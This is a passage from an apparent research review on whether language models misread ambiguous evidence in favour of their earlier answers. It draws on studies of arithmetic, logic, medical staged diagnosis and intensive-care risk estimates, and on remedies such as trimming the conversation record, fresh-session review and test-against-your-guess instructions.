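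The same rule can describe the two causes in the web shop example, starting from odds of 3 to 1 for the database. Suppose a message names the network link and should count 2 to 1 in the link's favour. A fair reader ends at 1.5 to 1, or 60% for the database. A reader with a prior weight of 0.5 first reduces the odds to the square root of 3, about 1.73 to 1. After the message, the odds are 0.87 to 1, or 46%, and the reader switches to the link. Even if the message favoured neither cause, this reader would fall from 75% to 63%. A reader who counts the ambiguous timeout as 1.5 to 1 in favour of the database behaves as if the prior weight *w* were about 1.37.

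In the nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested most thoroughly on arithmetic, the prior weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was always lower when the number came from a tool than when it came from a user. Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, had a weight of 0.00 after tool output, so its earlier preference between the two numbers had no effect on the result.

A prior weight (*w*) below one counts against the claim that models generally exaggerate what they already believe. It fits better with the view that models give way too easily, and with the overreaction to advice that Kumaran and colleagues found. A weight below one could be reasonable if a reader expects a source to make the same mistakes as itself, because a familiar wrong answer from that source is then weaker evidence. But a calculator is less likely than a person to share the model's mistakes, so this explanation predicts higher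 weights for tools, and the models had lower ones.

However, the law doesn't rule out a bias towards earlier answers, because the models hadn't given any earlier answers in the conversation. Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible earlier answer multiplied the odds in its favour by about four. If that boost applied on top of the law, a worthless message would move a model with a prior weight of 0.5 from odds of 3:1 to about 6.9:1, or from 75% to 87%. Every message in the arithmetic experiments also suggested a particular number, so we don't know whether the models would discount their beliefs in the same way after reading an unclear log line.

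Gemma 4 31B accepted a wrong number in 65.4% of cases when it was the model's own most common mistake, but in only 6.4% when it was a comparable wrong number. Much of this gap is what Bayes' rule requires rather than confirmation bias, because the same report should leave a plausible answer more probable than an implausible one. But even after the researchers accounted for the probability each model initially gave each number, being the model's most common mistake multiplied a number's odds of acceptance by 1.9 to 4.4 in models that didn't already accept nearly everything. This may be a genuine bias towards familiar answers, unless the initial probabilities understate how likely the models considered their most common mistakes.

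### When a correct judgement doesn't reach the answer

Kawada and Kellis also tested whether models' answers follow their judgements. They gave models logic problems that require setting statements to true or false so that every condition holds. A proposed solution is easy to check by going through the conditions one by one. When asked in separate conversations to judge faulty solutions, with room to show their working, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90%. But when a user or tool proposed the same solutions as answers, the models adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected all of them, adopted them all.

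The models may never have made the check while solving the problem, so they may not have been overruling their own judgement. Across the science problems, ten of the twelve models typically wrote at most 33 tokens of working, of the 4,096 allowed. Gemma 4 31B wrote more, and the share of wrong answers it adopted fell from 45% in its shortest attempts to 21% in its longest.

Experiments on the models' internal activity give some support to the stronger interpretation. In a Llama model, Kawada and Kellis could read from this activity whether the model had found a proposed answer valid, but shifting the activity along the direction that indicated this judgement barely changed the model's decision. In a Gemma model, the same kind of shift did change the decision. Some models may therefore represent a correct judgement without using it. The models in these experiments gave way to an outside suggestion,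 whereas those in Sadhu and colleagues' puzzles kept an earlier conclusion, so a gap between a model's judgement and its answer doesn't necessarily favour its first answer.

### Which evidence comes first

A model that answers before seeing all the evidence sees some of it earlier than the rest. If it gives more weight to early evidence, it will seem to defend its first answer even if that answer has no influence on its later judgment.

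In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the order of evidence, using real biological data. Each hypothesis made a claim such as "this drug makes this gene less active in this type of cancer cell". The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers ran each forecast separately, so the model never saw its earlier ones.

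The researchers measured the weight of each result in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. When they rearranged the same results, early ones tended to count for more. The largest such effect among the versions of a Qwen3 model they had trained for the task was 1.01 decibans, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.26. Letting the model reason first reduced the effect by about 0.5 decibans.

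The order effect differed in other experiments. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT favoured whichever passage came first, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B favoured the last, and order made almost no difference to GPT-4. Kawada and Kellis found that later messages had more influence. Experimenters therefore can't correct for order by assuming that the same position always has the advantage.

The weight a model gives a result can also depend on what other evidence accompanies it. If a supporting and an opposing result are independent, a fair reader should give the pair a weight equal to the sum of their separate weights. In the original Qwen3 model, answering without reasoning, the combined weight and the sum differed by 7.54 decibans, a factor of about 5.7. The likelihood ratio that a model assigns to a timeout on its own may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats the same line after other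 evidence.

Igoe and colleagues also sorted the experimental results by whether they supported the hypothesis, opposed it or were inconclusive. On average, all the models raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after opposing ones and changed them only slightly after inconclusive ones. These averages could hide the bias in question, even though they seem to show that the models handle unclear evidence well. If a model raised its probability after an inconclusive result when it already leaned towards the hypothesis, and lowered it when it leaned against, the two changes would cancel out. To detect this, the researchers would have to compare the effect of inconclusive results when the model started above 50% and when it started below. An inconclusive result can also be mild evidence against the hypothesis, as when a similar experiment fails to find an effect.

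The models changed their confidence too much overall. Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each change with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. In the original Qwen3 model without reasoning, only 13% of the average change was justified, measured on the logarithmic deciban scale. A result that model treated as 10 to 1 evidence should have counted as only about 1.35 to 1. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less.

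### The comparison these experiments leave out

None of these six studies compared two conversations that differed only in the earlier answer and were followed by the same ambiguous item. Xiao and Yu compared conversations with and without a wrong hypothesis, but the hypothesis was the user's and the documents were clear. Fong and colleagues used suitably ambiguous evidence, but they did not plant opposing answers or add a new item.

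Their stories would make a good starting point. In one copy of the concert story, the model's earlier reply could say that Alex wanted the narrator's company, and in the other it could say that he was only being polite. The user would then add that Alex had sent a message with the time and address. Since the user would express no distress or opinion in either copy, different readings of the message would be hard to attribute to user pressure.

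## What happens when medical evidence arrives in stages

Doctors usually hear a patient's symptoms first, then examine the patient, then wait for blood tests and scans. Many of the findings fit several diseases. A fast heart rate is common when a blood clot blocks an artery in the lungs (a pulmonary embolism), but fever and dehydration also cause it. A doctor who already suspects a clot can easily count the fast heart rate as further support. Researchers can therefore use medical cases to test how language models read realistic ambiguous evidence, and compare the models' readings with those of experienced doctors.

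Doctors distinguish two related diagnostic errors. Anchoring means giving too much weight to a first impression or an early piece of information. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence is sufficient. Either can lead to a wrong diagnosis even if the doctor never misreads an ambiguous finding. A doctor who stops after the first blood test doesn't see later results, and an anchored doctor may recognize that a scan is evidence against a clot but lower their estimate of its probability too little.

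### Rating one finding at a time

Medical schools use script concordance testing to assess reasoning under uncertainty. It isolates how someone interprets a single finding. Each question describes a patient, names a possible diagnosis and adds a new finding. The examinee rates how much the finding changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Answers are scored against those of a panel of experienced doctors, who often disagree. Usually, the panel's most common answer gets full credit, and other answers get partial credit in proportion to how many doctors chose them. If six of ten doctors choose 0, three choose +1 and one chooses −1, then 0 gets 1 point, +1 gets 3/6 and −1 gets 1/6.

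Because of this scoring, even specialists don't get close to 100%. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave such a test to 155 people. Students averaged 52, trainee doctors 71 and specialists 77.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) put 750 of these questions to four models and compared the models with over 1,500 medical students and doctors. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%. The published version covers ten models. According to PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but fell short of senior trainees and fully qualified doctors. Models trained to reason at length chose the extreme ratings too often.

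Models had particular trouble with findings that should have changed nothing. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, an article based on an interview with McCoy, reports that about 30% of the questions contained such a finding and that models treated it as significant roughly 90% of the time. Errors at that rate could lower a model's score by up to 27 points out of 100 (0.3 × 0.9), although partial credit would reduce the loss.

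Those findings have a likelihood ratio near 1, so this looks like the error the strict question is about. But the 90% figure covers movement in either direction, so it doesn't show a bias towards the named diagnosis. The diagnosis also came from the test rather than the model. The questions would still suit an experiment with two copies of a conversation record, because a panel of doctors has already judged which findings are neutral.

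### Several findings in a row

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used similar questions in sequence. Emergency doctors turned 194 real cases into 787 questions, each with three to five possible diagnoses. After each new finding, eight models rated its effect and re-ranked the diagnoses. Their ratings agreed moderately with the doctors' consensus, scoring 0.54 to 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The task was hard for doctors too, since two who rated the findings independently chose the same rating only 52.6% of the time.

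When a model rated a finding as making a diagnosis more or less likely, it moved that diagnosis in the corresponding direction in its ranking 87% to 100% of the time. These models' rankings seldom went against their own reading of the evidence, unlike the answers of some models in Sadhu and colleagues' puzzles.

The models differed much more in how often they rated a finding as relevant, meaning that they gave it a rating other than 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 737 such ratings in thinking mode and 418 without it, while GPT-5.2 gave 323 in thinking mode and 354 without it. Thinking mode therefore doesn't make every model rate more findings as relevant, although the results of McCoy and colleagues might suggest that it does.

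Mehandru and colleagues found that accuracy fell as findings accumulated, and they suspect that errors in earlier rankings carried over into later ones. But seven of the eight models did better when the findings came in stages than when they were given all the findings at once and asked for the diagnosis, which gives some reason to doubt this explanation. The gains ranged from 2 to 14 percentage points, and only Microsoft's small Phi-4 did worse. The staged version also asked the models to rank every diagnosis, which may have made them compare the alternatives more carefully. The main description of the staged prompt lists the case, the diagnoses and the new finding but not the model's earlier rankings, so it is unclear how errors would have carried over. Accuracy may instead have fallen because cases that need more findings are harder.

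A model can be weak at rating individual findings and still beat doctors at diagnosis. epocrates, a reference service for doctors, summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues in which a model identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. The model's lead was greatest when there was least information, as when a patient first arrives at the emergency department. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models were still poor at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking. These results can both be true, because a model can do worse early in a case than late and still be ahead of doctors at both points. The share of correct diagnoses doesn't show how a model or a doctor read each finding along the way.

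### Stopping too soon

Laban and colleagues found that premature answers also cause trouble in general conversation, but there it is hard to say when a model should have waited. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) established in advance when there was enough evidence for a diagnosis in 1,050 published medical cases. They split each case into single findings, about 26 on average, and gave the model ten possible diagnoses. After each finding, the model could wait or give a final diagnosis, which ended the case. Three other models had independently marked the first finding at which only one diagnosis remained possible, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. The marked finding was, on average, the 21st.

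The table shows how often seven of the models answered before that point and how often their diagnoses were right. The accuracy figures exclude unanswered cases.

| Model | Too early, no thinking | Too early, thinking | Accuracy, no thinking | Accuracy, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
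| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

With ten options, Qwen3-8B did little better than guessing. Some of the other early answers were only slightly early. Allowing a leeway of two findings cuts Qwen3.8-27B's rate with thinking off from 36.6% to 21.0%, but makes little difference to the rates with thinking on, which stay above 85%.

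Thinking mode's effect here is surprising because it had removed or reduced errors in several of the experiments on puzzles and running totals. One possible explanation is that reasoning about three or four findings tends to lead a model to commit to one of the diagnoses. In thinking mode, the Qwen models gave nearly all their probability to a single diagnosis at almost every stage. But Feng and colleagues measured this probability after the model had written its reasoning, so it may only reflect an answer already reached in that reasoning.

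Some models stop too soon, but others often give no diagnosis. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two versions of Moonshot's Kimi, all run without thinking, never gave a diagnosis in about a third of cases. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 answered too early in 11.3% of cases and gave no diagnosis in 59.8%.

To measure the harm from early answers, Feng and colleagues took the cases that each model had answered too early and replaced the attempted diagnosis with "wait". They then continued presenting the findings and let the model answer once the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy in these cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of these models could evidently use the later findings, so many of their original errors came from stopping too early rather than misreading the evidence.

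But blocking the answer also kept it out of the conversation record, which showed only that the model had waited. The experiment therefore shows what models do with later findings when they haven't committed to a diagnosis. A model that had told a doctor "this is a pulmonary embolism" and then received the same findings might read them differently. Testing that would require leaving the early diagnosis in the record and continuing the case.

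The order of the findings mattered for much the same reason. When the researchers shuffled the findings that came before the decisive one, the outcome changed in 29% to 53% of comparisons. When the model waited for the decisive finding in both orders, the outcome changed in only 4% to 21% of comparisons, and the model's probabilities for the ten diagnoses were nearly identical. This counts against strong anchoring on early findings, although it leaves out cases where an early finding had already led the model to answer.

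Feng and colleagues also inserted a misleading finding early in 318 cases, in a strong and a weak version that favoured the same wrong diagnosis. The strong version immediately raised the model's probability for that diagnosis by 11 to 25 points more than the weak one did. After all the original findings had arrived, a difference of 4 to 13 points remained. This could be anchoring, or it could be a fair reading of the evidence, since the strong finding supported the wrong diagnosis better and would still make it somewhat more likely unless the later findings ruled it out completely. The researchers measured these probabilities in conversations where the model had given no diagnosis, so only the early finding can have caused the difference.

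### The model's own earlier estimate

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a breathing machine. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model estimated each patient's risk of needing one within the next day. In one condition the model received only the patient's current data, and in the other it also received its own previous estimate.

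For Qwen3-8B, the main model, seeing the previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. It also rose in the seven other models, by as little as 0.4 points in one. In Qwen3-8B, it rose again when the researchers replaced the breathing machine with drugs that raise blood pressure.

Qwen3-8B was very bad at this task to begin with. Its Brier score was 0.281 without the earlier estimate and 0.284 with it, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Seeing the earlier estimate also raised its risk estimates by 9.5 points on average. At most half of the estimates concerned patients who needed the machine within a day, so a general rise would add to the average error even if the model didn't cling to what it had said. If the true share was 31%, a uniform rise of 9.5 points would account for the whole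 increase:

change in error = 0.69 × 9.5 − 0.31 × 9.5 ≈ 3.6 points

A second experiment shows the influence of the earlier estimate more clearly. Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data the same and changed only the earlier estimate, setting it to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Moving it from 10% to 90% raised Qwen3-8B's new estimate by 26 points on average. This effect is hard to justify, because the model already had data from the previous 24 hours, which in every case included the patient's whole stay in intensive care so far. The earlier estimate could add little to that, except perhaps a hint about trends that the data summary had left out.

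But the visible number might just pull the new estimate towards itself, as Gemma's visible answer did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. To examine how the model reads evidence, we need Zeng and Zhang's reverse experiments, which kept the model's earlier estimate fixed and changed the new breathing data.

Qwen3-8B nearly always moved its estimate in the right direction, and moved it further when the data changed more. It reacted more to signs of worsening than to signs of improvement. Strong signs of worsening raised its estimate by 45 percentage points on average, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. An estimate of 20% can rise further than it can fall, so the researchers divided each change by the largest possible change in that direction. A rise from 20% to 60% and a fall from 20% to 10% would then both count as one half. After this adjustment, the model still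 reacted more to worsening when the evidence was strong.

The model gave more weight to bad news than to good news whatever its earlier estimate, and did so most when that estimate had been lowest. The adjusted difference was 0.32 in that group and 0.04 to 0.07 in the others. If the model had been reading evidence as support for its earlier answers, it should have given more weight to bad news after a high estimate and to good news after a low one. The pattern looks more like a general tendency to respond to signs of danger. Worsening data may also be more informative than an improvement of the same size, which would justify part of the difference.

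Zeng and Zhang also gave the model neutral findings and findings it had already seen. The neutral findings changed none of its estimates, and the repeated ones changed only 3%. Of these medical experiments, this one comes closest to testing the strict question, because the model could see its earlier estimate and the new information favoured neither outcome. The model didn't treat that information as support for its estimate. But the result covers only one small model, and a neutral measurement may be easier to dismiss than a fast heart rate in a patient with a suspected clot. The irrelevant findings in script concordance tests are easier to mistake for evidence, which may be why the models did so much worse there.

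### New diagnoses in place of new findings

Patients and colleagues also suggest other diseases during a diagnosis. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 17 models with a method called Stick-or-Switch, using three sets of medical questions. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong one. If it chose correctly, each later turn offered another wrong answer, and the model could stick to its choice or switch. The earlier answer was therefore the model's own, but the later turns added no new information about the patient.

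Most models answered fewer questions correctly than when they saw all the options at once. On questions based on the US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell by an average of 16.4 percentage points. GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points on a set of difficult real cases, while Qwen3-32B lost 40 to 60 points across the three sets.

Part of this loss comes from the scoring. One switch ended the sequence, so the model could not return to the right answer. A model that made the right choice 90% of the time in each of three turns would finish with 0.9³, or 73%. If it would have picked the right answer from the full list 80% of the time, it would seem to have lost 7 percentage points by answering over several turns, even though it was no more likely to make a mistake in the last turn than in the first. The scoring can't fully explain the largest losses, which fit the view that models give up their answers too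 easily. A model that defended its diagnoses should have gained from a test that only required it to keep its first choice.

Models were worse at sticking with "none of the above" than with a correct diagnosis. To test this, the researchers removed the right answer, so that rejecting every suggestion was correct. The average loss on the licensing questions was 32.4 points, twice the loss for right answers. GPT-5.2 had hardly ever abandoned a correct diagnosis on the difficult real cases, but it lost 29.5 points on the same cases when it had to keep rejecting wrong ones. Models may abandon "none of the above" more easily because it doesn't name a disease, or because they have learned that exam questions nearly always include the right answer.

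Giving up "none of the above" is right when the new suggestion is the correct diagnosis. Guo and colleagues therefore took models that had correctly rejected one wrong diagnosis and offered them either the right diagnosis or another wrong one. A model that judged suggestions on their merits would switch far more often when offered the right diagnosis. Many models switched about equally often in both cases, in up to half of the conversations. The likelihood ratio of a switch by such a model is close to 1, so a doctor learns almost nothing from the switch about whether the new diagnosis is right.

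## Changing the prompt or the conversation record

Developers who use a model through a company's interface usually can't retrain it, but they decide what text it receives. In the web shop example, they could delete the database diagnosis before the model sees the timeout, or leave it in and tell the model to look for evidence against it.

### Leaving out past replies

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested deleting parts of the record in 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds, on subjects from coding to creative writing. Four models answered each user message after the first, using either the full record or one of four shorter versions: Qwen3-4B, a small DeepSeek-R1 model, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. The first version replaced every past reply with a placeholder, the second replaced each reply with a one-sentence summary, the third kept only the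 latest exchange, and the fourth kept only the current message. GPT-5 then judged whether the full or the shorter record led to the better answer. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 74.

Summaries matched or beat the full record on quality for three of the four models. Keeping only the latest exchange did too, with roughly an eighth of the text. Placeholders did so for only one model, and deleting everything did so for none. The standard was lenient, since a shorter record could count as a match even if the full one won somewhat more often.

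Whether a model needs its old replies depends on the request. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the messages as new requests that made sense on their own, and removing the old replies made little difference for these. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and 33.1% referred back without such detail. On both kinds of follow-up, answers written without the old replies still won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2, often because the user's earlier messages contained enough information. But one user who had asked for references then wrote "The second one is not working", which can't be understood without the list.

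Old replies also caused errors. One user had received code for a method of grouping data and then asked for a different method. With the old code in view, the model copied a setting that belonged only to the first method, which caused a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5 found such carry-over in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. When the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, the carry-over disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This suggests that length alone didn't cause it, though the result is unsurprising because unrelated text contains nothing relevant to carry over.

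In the main experiment, the past replies came from other models, such as GPT-4. When each model saw its own past replies instead, the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better with placeholders than with the full record, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with the full record. The first two models may have relied too heavily on their own words, or their replies may have been worse than those in the original conversations.

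Huang and colleagues also removed past replies from 103 of Laban and colleagues' mathematics problems, in which the user reveals the task piece by piece, and accuracy partly recovered. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) explains such recoveries by treating each past reply as an interpretation of the task that goes out of date as the user adds details. That explanation fits these problems well because the model makes its first attempts without most of the facts. It fits the web shop less well because the database is still the better guess after an ambiguous timeout. Deleting a diagnosis that is still reasonable may therefore help less, or not at all.

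### The answer, its author and its reasoning

Deleting a model's earlier reply removes the answer, the sign that the model gave it, and the reasoning behind it. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, varied these separately. Qwen3.5-27B first answered multiple-choice questions that it got right only some of the time. It then received a note from another participant naming an option, sometimes with an argument. The table compares the model's final answers in two conditions, one where it saw no earlier answer and one where it saw its own answer and reasoning.

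| Note | Result measured | No earlier answer in view | Answer and reasoning in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option, no argument | wrong answers corrected | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Right option, sound argument | wrong answers corrected | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Wrong option, no argument | right answers abandoned | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Wrong option, false argument | right answers abandoned | 40.2% | 20.5% |

Hiding the earlier answer makes it much easier to get the model to correct a mistake, but also to abandon a right answer. Part of the gap in the first row would exist without any note, because the model corrected 21.4% of its wrong answers when it tried again without seeing its earlier answer and 8.5% when it saw it. After accounting for this difference, showing the earlier answer and reasoning still reduced the note's benefit by 40 percentage points.

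Ni found that the same text protected right answers about equally well whoever it was attributed to. It reduced the effect of the bare wrong note by 22.2 points when presented as another participant's solution and by 22.3 when presented as the model's own. Relabelling the model's answer as the user's lowered overconfidence in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, but Ni's result suggests that it may not make an answer easier to change. Removing only the reasoning made no detectable difference against the bare wrong note, but reduced protection against the false argument by 8.8 points. A developer who deletes the model's reasoning but keeps the diagnosis may therefore keep much of the original text's influence. Ni tested only one model, with its thinking mode off.

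A model that drops a wrong answer does not necessarily find the right one. *AhaPro* (2026) tested two Qwen models on rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for words. The models had reached 60 and 44 wrong solutions, respectively. When the experimenters removed the earlier reasoning but kept the picture and the conflicts already noted, the rate at which the models kept their wrong solutions fell by 31.7 and 38.6 percentage points. But the models found the right solution only slightly more often, and they made more errors on puzzles they had previously solved.

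### Checking in a fresh session

Another remedy is to have the model review its finished work without the conversation that produced it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Opus reviewed them either in the original session or in a fresh one. As controls, it also reviewed them a second time in the original session, and in a fresh session that included the original request. The F1 score in the table combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors.

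| Review | Errors found | Reports that were planted errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session scored clearly higher than a second review in the original session, so reviewing twice doesn't explain its score. But it didn't score clearly higher than a single review in the original session. It found slightly fewer errors than the single review and scored higher only because it raised fewer false alarms. In the first version of the paper, Song reported clear advantages over all three alternatives. Song later found that two of those advantages came from the first of three runs, and excluded another run whose records couldn't be verified.

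Opus also reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh one, while the scoring program compared both sets of reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors. This could have favoured either session. Using planted errors may also understate the value of a fresh session, because the model had no earlier reasons for those errors that might have led it to defend them.

### The web shop in three versions

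Whether deleting text helps or hurts a developer depends on where the useful facts are. Suppose the complaint about the checkout page leaves the database and the network link equally likely to be the cause. The model asks whether traffic has risen, and the engineer replies "Yes, since Monday", which favours the database by 3 to 1. The model names the database, and the engineer then pastes in the ambiguous timeout, which should leave the model's confidence in the database at 75%.

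| Version | What the model sees | Fair confidence in the database | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | everything | 75% | the model counts the timeout as support and rises to 82% |
| Past replies removed | the complaint, "Yes, since Monday" and the timeout | 75% if it guesses the question, 50% if not | the engineer's "Yes" has lost its meaning |
| Fresh session | the timeout and the two possible causes | 50% | the model doesn't know that traffic has risen |

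The fresh session gives the wrong confidence but can still interpret the log line correctly. The developer can ask it only which cause the timeout favours and by how much, then use the answer to update the earlier odds of 3 to 1.

This works only if the fresh session includes any background facts that affect what the line means, such as a surge in traffic that makes timeouts more typical of an overloaded database. Alternatively, the developer could delete only the sentence that names the database and keep the question about traffic. Huang and colleagues, Ni and Song tested neither arrangement in their experiments.

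### Telling the model to test against its guess

Instructions are meant to change how the model uses its earlier answer, which stays in view. Jhaveri and colleagues tried this in their rule-discovery game, which they adapted from psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 experiment. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 12, −36 and −36. In each of 45 rounds, it guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers and learns whether they fit. In one example, the rule is that all the numbers are even, but the model guesses that the second and third must be equal. It tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6. Both fit the rule, so it keeps its wrong guess. Trying 2, 4, 6 would have exposed the mistake, because those numbers fit the rule even though the second and third differ.

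The researchers ran 80 games with each of 11 combinations of model and thinking mode. Without special instructions, 58% to 88% of the proposed triples fitted the model's current guess, depending on the combination. The researchers then tried two methods that had helped people:

- **Think-in-Opposites** told the model to pick a feature of the last example and try numbers that were opposite in that respect.
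- **Dual-Goal** asked for two rules, one for triples called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for triples called MED, which don't. The feedback was "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no".

The table shows how often the models that reasoned at length found the rule. The number in brackets is the ratio of tests that contradicted the current guess to tests that agreed with it.

| Model | No instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
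|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

Among models that reasoned at length, average success across the two methods rose from 42% to 56%. In the other models, Think-in-Opposites raised success by 6.3 points, Dual-Goal lowered it by 6.0, and neither reliably changed the ratio.

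It is less certain that the models improved because they tested their guesses more harshly. QwQ-32B gained 9 points under Think-in-Opposites while its ratio hardly changed. When the researchers gave the models a list of equally likely rules in a shorter version of the game, Think-in-Opposites doubled the ratio in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but success did not rise in the first and rose by only 2 points in the second. The method may therefore help partly by making models think of more possible rules, though the shorter games allowed only four tests.

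A test that fits the current guess can also be a good one. For example, if a model guesses that all the numbers must be even, but the hidden rule is that they must be multiples of four, trying 2, 6, 10 refutes the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that most of their hidden rules were broad, so models usually needed to test numbers that didn't fit their guesses.

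The gain partly carried over to a second task, in which the model had to work out which objects switch on a machine and how they combine. The Think-in-Opposites instruction raised reasoning models' success rate by an average of 9 percentage points, and Qwen3-32B's from 57% to 86%. The researchers also trained Qwen3 models on tests proposed in the number game under this instruction. Without the instruction, the trained 32B model solved 77% of the machine problems, but the trained 8B model barely improved, from 32% to 34%.

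The pattern was reversed in competition mathematics, where the models could try again up to five times after learning that an answer was wrong. The trained 8B model eventually solved 60% of one problem set and 40% of a harder one, compared with 33% and 30% for the untrained model. The 32B model's gains were too small to be reliable.

All of these tasks gave clear feedback, and Jhaveri and colleagues say they studied how models select evidence rather than how they interpret it. In the web shop, a similar instruction might lead the model to ask for network logs, but it wouldn't show the model how to interpret the ambiguous timeout. Telling Xiao and Yu's search agents to seek opposing evidence also had mixed effects, even though the documents were clear.

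### Asking whether the model could be wrong

A user can also question an answer after the model has given it. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, "Could you be wrong?" after each of three flawed answers. When asked to assign words to "Sara" or "John", the model had given "home" to Sara and "career" to John. After the question, it pointed out the stereotype. It had also answered a medical question about an organ that doesn't exist, and when questioned, it noted that the disease seemed to be fictional. In the third case, it had explained that too much choice makes people less satisfied, and it then added that some experiments had failed to replicate the effect. Hills got similar results when repeating each case more than ten times, and comparable ones with three other models.

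These cases show that a model can have information about a flaw in its answer but mention it only when asked. They don't show that the question makes answers more accurate, because every first answer was flawed and "yes" was therefore always a good reply. Hills didn't measure accuracy, try the question on sound answers, or compare it with a neutral request such as "tell me more". He and colleagues found that "Are you sure?" can lower accuracy, so testing sound answers is essential.

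A model that is 75% sure of the database should acknowledge a one-in-four chance of being wrong. But asking whether it could be wrong adds no evidence about the web shop, so its confidence should change only if it finds a reason it had overlooked. In an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig that Hills cites, people estimated a fact, considered why they might be wrong, and estimated it again. The benefit came from combining the two estimates, which a developer doesn't do when replacing the first answer with the second.

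General warnings about bias can also backfire. *CogBias* (2026) reports that, across three models, debiasing instructions raised accuracy by 6.6 points on questions about framing, where wording affects a choice. But they lowered accuracy by 21.0 points on questions about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards.

### Plain errors and unclear evidence

Researchers have tested most of these remedies only on problems with a definite right answer. Song planted errors, Ni used exam questions, and Jhaveri and colleagues gave clear feedback after every test. Rebus puzzles are less clear-cut, because a picture can suggest several words, but each has an intended solution. Huang and colleagues' real conversations included open-ended requests, but the judge compared the quality of the answers, not how the models interpreted evidence. Hills's example about choice involved mixed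 research findings, but he didn't check whether the model weighed them correctly.

Zeng and Zhang tested two instructions on real patient data that often left the outcome uncertain. One told Qwen3-8B to assess the current data before considering its earlier estimate of the patient's risk. The other warned that the earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date. The instructions reduced the earlier estimate's average influence by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points. The first didn't make the model more accurate. The second didn't help the model judge when its earlier estimate was right, and it increased the average error by 0.39 points.

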